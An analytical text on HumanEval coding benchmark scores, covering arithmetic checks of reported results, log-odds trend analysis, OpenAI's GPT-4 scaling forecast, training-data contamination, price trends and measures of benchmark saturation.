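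### An arithmetic check

Some differences in method show up in the score itself. A single greedy run solves a whole number of HumanEval's 164 problems, so its score must be a multiple of 1/164. A reader can check whether a reported score fits this pattern by multiplying the percentage by 1.64, rounding to the nearest whole number, and converting that back into a percentage, which should round to the reported score. Code Llama's 48.8% gives 80 problems, and 80/164 is 48.78%, which rounds to 48.8%.

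| Model | Published score | Nearest count | Exact percentage | Fits a single run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama, 34 billion | 48.8% | 80 | 48.78% | yes |
| Code Llama - Python, 34 billion | 53.7% | 88 | 53.66% | yes |
| Code Llama - Instruct, 70 billion | 67.8% | 111 | 67.68% | no |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.1% | 79 | 48.17% | only if truncated |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 110 | 67.07% | only if truncated |
| Claude 2 | 71.2% | 117 | 71.34% | no |
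| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 74.4% | 122 | 74.39% | yes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.9% | 139 | 84.76% | no |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 148 | 90.24% | yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 92.0% | 151 | 92.07% | only if truncated |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 89.0% | 146 | 89.02% | yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 93.7% | 154 | 93.90% | no |

Truncating a score, which means cutting off the extra digits instead of rounding, can make equal scores look different. Rozière and colleagues list PaLM-Coder at 35.9% and the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama at 36.0%. If these scores come from single runs, both models solved 59 of the 164 problems, or 35.98%, and someone truncated PaLM-Coder's score.

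If one score fits, that is only weak evidence that it came from a single run. Only 165 of the 1,001 percentages with one decimal place are possible results of a single run, so an arbitrary figure would fit about one time in six, or about one in four if truncated figures also count. Several scores together give stronger evidence. Of the 17 pass@1 scores that Rozière and colleagues report for their own models and Llama 2, 16 fit after ordinary rounding, which is consistent with their statement that they used greedy decoding. The exception is the 67.8% for Code Llama - Instruct.

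A score may fail the check because the tester averaged several attempts, used a different number of problems, or copied a digit incorrectly. Codex's 28.8% and StarCoder's 33.6% both fail, as expected for averages over 200 solutions. The Code Llama - Instruct score could be a misprint of 67.7%, which would fit the stated method, or an average, which would contradict it. We can't tell which from the arithmetic. Three of the four Claude scores in the table also can't come from a single run on 164 problems, however the tester rounded them. Averaging would explain this, and would make those scores vary less than scores from a single run.

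### What a report should state

To make a HumanEval score comparable with others, a report should state:

- the exact version of the model, and whether it is a base or chat model
- the full prompt, including any added file name or standing instructions, and the amount of reasoning allowed
- the temperature, how the tester chose it, and the number of solutions generated per problem
- the limit on the length of an answer, and the rule for extracting code from it
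- the version of the problems and tests, and the time limit for running them
- the number of problems solved, preferably with the result for each one
- the source of every score that the developer copied

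## Using the scores to track trends and make forecasts

### Points and odds

The best published score rose from Codex's 28.8% to GPT-4's 67.0% in 20 months, then to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 92.0% in another 15. A model at 67.0% can gain at most 33 points, so the drop from a 38-point gain to a 25-point gain may not mean that progress slowed.

Percentage scores cannot exceed 100%, but log-odds have no upper limit. The odds of success, p/(1−p), are the number of problems solved for each one failed, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, ln(p/(1−p)). Codex solved 0.40 problems for each one it failed, GPT-4 solved 2.03 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11.5. The odds therefore rose 5.0-fold and then 5.7-fold, gains of 1.61 and 1.73 in log-odds. The second gain was slightly larger and took five months less, so the apparent slowdown in percentage scores comes from the 100% ceiling.

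That conclusion depends on using the base model's 67.0% for GPT-4. Starting from the 85% or so that one user got with the chat version reverses the result:

| Step | Months | Points gained | Log-odds gained | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex to GPT-4 at 67.0% | 20 | 38.2 | 1.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 at 67.0% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 25.0 | 1.73 | 0.12 |
| Codex to GPT-4 at 85% | 20 | 56.2 | 2.64 | 0.13 |
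| GPT-4 at 85% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 7.0 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

Progress speeds up after GPT-4 if we use 67.0% as its score, but slows to about a third of its earlier pace if we use 85%. Codex was a base model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a chat model, so the series includes a switch from one kind to the other. The choice of GPT-4 score determines whether the effect of that switch is counted in the step before GPT-4 or the step after it.

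Log-odds also magnify small differences between scores near 100%. One more solved problem adds 0.03 to the log-odds at GPT-4's 67.0% but 0.09 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 92.0%. If the two scores are treated as independent measurements, the gain of 1.73 between them has a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.4, so the difference between 1.61 and 1.73 is too small to be meaningful.

Extending a curve into the future is harder still. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a straight line and two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, to ten data points showing the best HumanEval score at each date. Krakauer compared the fits using AIC, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The Gompertz curve had the lowest, and therefore best, AIC at 34.7, followed by the logistic at 35.8 and the straight line at 37.0. These small differences give little reason to prefer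 one curve, and the Gompertz curve levels off at 104%, an impossible score. Even with scores above 90% in the data, ten points were too few to show where the rise would end.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

A forecast can also start from the computing power used in training, or compute, instead of the date. OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4 and registered it before training ended. It relied on the relationship

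−E[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k)

where C is the training compute, E is the average over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants that the forecaster estimates from smaller models. (This k has nothing to do with the k in pass@k.) As compute grows, the right side shrinks towards zero, so pass rates approach 100%.

OpenAI first measured how often smaller models solved each problem. These models were trained in a similar way to GPT-4, with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. A model that never solves a problem has a pass rate of zero, which has no finite logarithm, and very low pass rates take too many samples to estimate. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. It divided the other 149 into six groups by how difficult they were for the smaller models, and made a prediction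 for each group.

As an invented example of the extrapolation, suppose the left side of the equation is 4 for a model trained with 1/10,000 of the final compute and 3 for one trained with 1/1,000. Ten times the compute has multiplied the value by 0.75. Under the law, every further tenfold increase does the same, so the three needed to reach the final compute give 3 × 0.75³, or about 1.27. Converted back from logarithms, the three values correspond to typical pass rates of 2%, 5% and a predicted 28%.

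OpenAI published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that the predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. This is good evidence that performance on a group of problems can follow a regular pattern across a thousandfold increase in compute. Readers can check only one of the six groups, though, so the evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published all the charts.

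The forecast predicted a different quantity from the 67.0% that GPT-4 scored. It left out 15 problems and predicted the average logarithm of the pass rates, which does not determine their average. Suppose one model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while a second model solves both 50% of the time. Both models have a pass@1 of 50%, but their average natural logarithms are −1.20 and −0.69. The first model's is lower because the logarithm gives more weight to problems that a model rarely solves. From a forecast of −1.20, we could infer only that pass@1 would be at least 30%, because the average pass rate is never lower than the exponential of the average logarithm.

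Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar law that predicts the benchmark score itself. They used the logarithm of the average pass rate, whereas OpenAI had used the average of the logarithms, and added a constant for any failures that more compute would not remove. They tested models from Pythia, an open family with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. They repeatedly fitted the law to models trained with less compute and used it to predict the score of the model trained with the most.

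For one attempt per problem on GSM8K, the predictions became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. OpenAI's forecast extrapolated ten times further. The two results are compatible because the models, problems and predicted quantities were all different, but the later GSM8K result is a reason not to assume that a thousandfold extrapolation will usually work. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting the score from the probability a model assigned to the reference solutions. The constants in that law stayed stable across a roughly 100,000-fold range of compute, but its predictions were only about as accurate as the compute law's.

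Both methods need a family of models trained in much the same way, with known compute. The public HumanEval scores come from different developers, who changed their data and training methods from one model to the next and often kept their compute secret. An outsider therefore could not have repeated OpenAI's forecast from published scores.

### National gaps and falling prices

Trend trackers outside the AI companies have used HumanEval to compare countries and prices. Stanford University's institute HAI publishes a yearly survey of the field called the AI Index. In its 2025 edition, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) gives the gaps between leading American and Chinese models on four tests:

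| Test | Gap at end of 2023 | Gap at end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 31.6 points | 3.7 points |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 13.5 | 8.1 |

Chinese models clearly improved a great deal. The best American score cannot have fallen, so the best Chinese score must have risen by at least 27.9 points. But the final gap of 3.7 points is weak evidence of how close the two countries were. It equals about six problems, which is not a statistically significant difference between two separately measured scores near 90%, and the leading models had little room to score higher. Stanford HAI itself describes HumanEval and MMLU as saturated. On MMMU, which it lists among the more challenging tests, more than half of the gap remained.

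The 2023 HumanEval gap between US and Chinese models still appeared in news coverage in 2026. The Next Web, in *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), contrasted a current gap of 2.7% with one of 17.5 to 31.6 points in May 2023. The upper figure matches the HumanEval gap, which the AI Index's 2025 edition dates to the end of 2023. The range omits the smallest of that edition's four gaps, 13.5 points on MMMU, which makes the starting gap look larger.

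The research group Epoch AI avoids the benchmark's ceiling by tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. In its data, the cheapest model scoring at least 67% on HumanEval in March 2023 was GPT-4, at $37.50 per million tokens. By July 2024 it was the smallest Llama 3.1 model, at $0.10, a 375-fold fall in price in 16 months.

How fast the price falls depends heavily on the score chosen as the threshold. The trend lines fitted to the prices imply a fall of about 36-fold a year for a score of 67%, but about ninefold a year for 71%. Across all six benchmarks in the analysis, the rates range from ninefold to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 67% and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 71%, so the older and weaker model family appears to overtake GPT-4 within three months at less than a tenth of the price. This is probably because 67% is the base model's score.

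The overall fall in price depends less on GPT-4's score. If GPT-4 belongs at 85%, it can be compared with Microsoft's Phi 4, which is in the same data, scored 87% and cost $0.12 in December 2024. The price still fell more than 300-fold in 21 months. However, price per token doesn't measure the cost of solving a problem, because some models write far more tokens than others. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the same question, cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

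### Contamination and newer problems

Using HumanEval scores to track trends or make forecasts assumes that higher scores reflect greater ability. Higher scores could also reflect contamination, because the problems have been public since July 2021. OpenAI found text from 25% of them in GPT-4's training data. The base model scored 65.58% on the remaining problems and 67.0% on all of them, which suggests that contamination added little to its score.

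The check could have missed a sizeable effect, though. If a quarter of the problems were contaminated, the two percentages imply a score of about 71% on those problems, 5.7 points higher than on the rest. With only about 41 problems in the contaminated group, the 95% interval for this difference is roughly −11 to +22 points. The two groups may also have differed in difficulty.

The method for finding contaminated problems has limits. OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the texts, took three random 50-character pieces of each problem, and counted the problem as contaminated if any piece appeared in the training data. This can miss a problem whose wording was changed slightly, or flag one that only shares a common phrase with the training data. OpenAI searched only for the question, not the answer, so it could miss a copied solution with a different description. The search also covered only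 the base model's training data. OpenAI thought contamination was unlikely in the much smaller data used for chat training but did not check, and chat models account for all of the record's rise above 67%.

Another way to detect contamination is to compare a model's results on problems published before and after its training data ends. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues did this for GPT-4 with Codeforces problems in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond*. For problems published before the September 2021 cutoff, GPT-4's programs passed more tests when the problem appeared more often on GitHub, even after adjusting for difficulty. Later problems showed no such link. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 benefited from seeing some Codeforces problems. The same comparison is impossible within HumanEval because OpenAI published all 164 problems at once, two months before the cutoff.

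*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) dates its problems, which makes it routine to compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff. It contains 612 problems from contests held on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and August 2024. A 33-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September. GPT-4o's results also dropped around its training cutoff. The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode, while results on AtCoder stayed fairly steady, so the effect of contamination depends on where the problems come from.

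Jain and colleagues then compared 2023–24 models on the easier LiveCodeBench problems and on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. The correlation was 0.72, and the models formed two groups. Base models and closed models (those available only through a company's service) scored about the same on both tests. Many open-weight models with further training did well on HumanEval+ but poorly on LiveCodeBench's newer problems. DeepSeek's smallest instruction-tuned model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on LiveCodeBench. The 33-billion-parameter version trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 4.3 points on HumanEval+ and by 16.2 points on LiveCodeBench's code-generation problems.

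Jain and colleagues interpret this as possible overfitting to HumanEval. The models might have been trained on the problems themselves, or their training might have concentrated on similar short exercises, as Codex-S's did in 2021. In either case, the score overstates how well they handle other problems. This matters most for the open-weight series, where some of the apparent catching-up in 2023 and 2024 probably did not carry over to new problems. The best-score series is more reliable, because closed models set most of its records after 2022 and the closed models in this comparison did about equally well on both tests.

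Results on other subjects also support a real rise in ability. Krakauer analysed 19 models that had scores on HumanEval and four tests of knowledge, mathematics and science. A single common factor explained 90% of the variation in scores, so models that did well on HumanEval generally did well on the other tests. Leaked HumanEval problems alone could not produce that pattern. But the evidence is weaker than the 90% figure suggests, because later models tend to be better at everything, which raises the correlation between any two tests, and because contamination may have affected the other tests too.

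### Measuring saturation

By the end of 2024, the best models' scores were too close together for HumanEval to rank them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the point where a benchmark can no longer reliably separate the top models and their scores are approaching its practical ceiling. They measure it with an index based on the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅:

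index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the difference is small compared with SE, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more high saturation. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they calculate the error as if a test with n questions had only √n questions.

For example, five HumanEval scores from 2024 (93.7%, 92.0%, 90.2%, 89.0% and 88.1%) span 5.6 points. If √164 (about 12.8) is used as the number of problems, the standard error is 11.3 points, R is 0.50 and the index is 0.78, which counts as high. With all 164 problems, the standard error is 3.2 points and the index is 0.04, which counts as low. Across their whole sample, Akhtar and colleagues found that using the full number of questions kept the benchmarks in a similar order but left only 18.3% of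 them in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one has saturated.

Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, which include HumanEval, 29 had high or very high saturation. Larger tests were less saturated, though this is partly because the formula gives them smaller errors. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private. New questions did not prevent saturation. LiveCodeBench had a saturation score of 0.77, so a test can limit contamination and still fail to separate the best models.

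A saturated benchmark may still yield some information if researchers look beyond the score. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), AI judges compared how models had solved tasks that were no longer difficult. The comparisons predicted the models' ability on harder tasks with 5.3 times less error than a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of earlier ones. The method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, and in coding it relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. Published HumanEval results from 2021 to 2024 usually consist of a single percentage, so such a judge would have little to examine.

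### What trackers use now

Most trackers have moved to harder tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that recent reports on leading models omit MMLU and MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, in favour of tests such as GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI. A missing score is therefore not a sign of a weak result. This shift also makes long series difficult to maintain, because no single test has scores for both the oldest and the newest models.

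Combined indices can bridge that gap. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one connect the two, so HumanEval scores can still help place early models on a scale that also covers later ones. Simply combining old tests does not solve the problem. Krakauer built a scale from 0 to 100 out of five benchmarks, including HumanEval, and two reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, reached 100.

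Other trackers measure how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that models can complete. This scale has no fixed maximum, and an hour means the same in any year. But people have to attempt the tasks, which becomes expensive as the tasks grow longer. The time allowed can also change whether AI systems or people score higher. According to Stanford HAI, the best AI systems of 2024 scored four times as high as human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from that year, when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours.
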